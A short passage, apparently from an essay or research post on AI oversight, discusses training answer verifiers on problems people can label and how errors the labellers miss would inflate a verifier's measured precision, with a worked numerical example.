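Another option is to train the verifier on problems that people can still label and then use it on harder ones. The improvement that Chen and colleagues found on another model's solutions is mildly encouraging, but those problems still had known answers. None of these experiments tested a verifier on errors that its labellers could not recognise.

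Such a test would be hard to run because errors that the labellers miss also corrupt the measurements. Suppose the labellers mark as correct the same 20 wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Training on those labels then rewards the verifier for accepting these answers, and a test labelled by the same people would show its precision as 100% instead of the true 97.8%.
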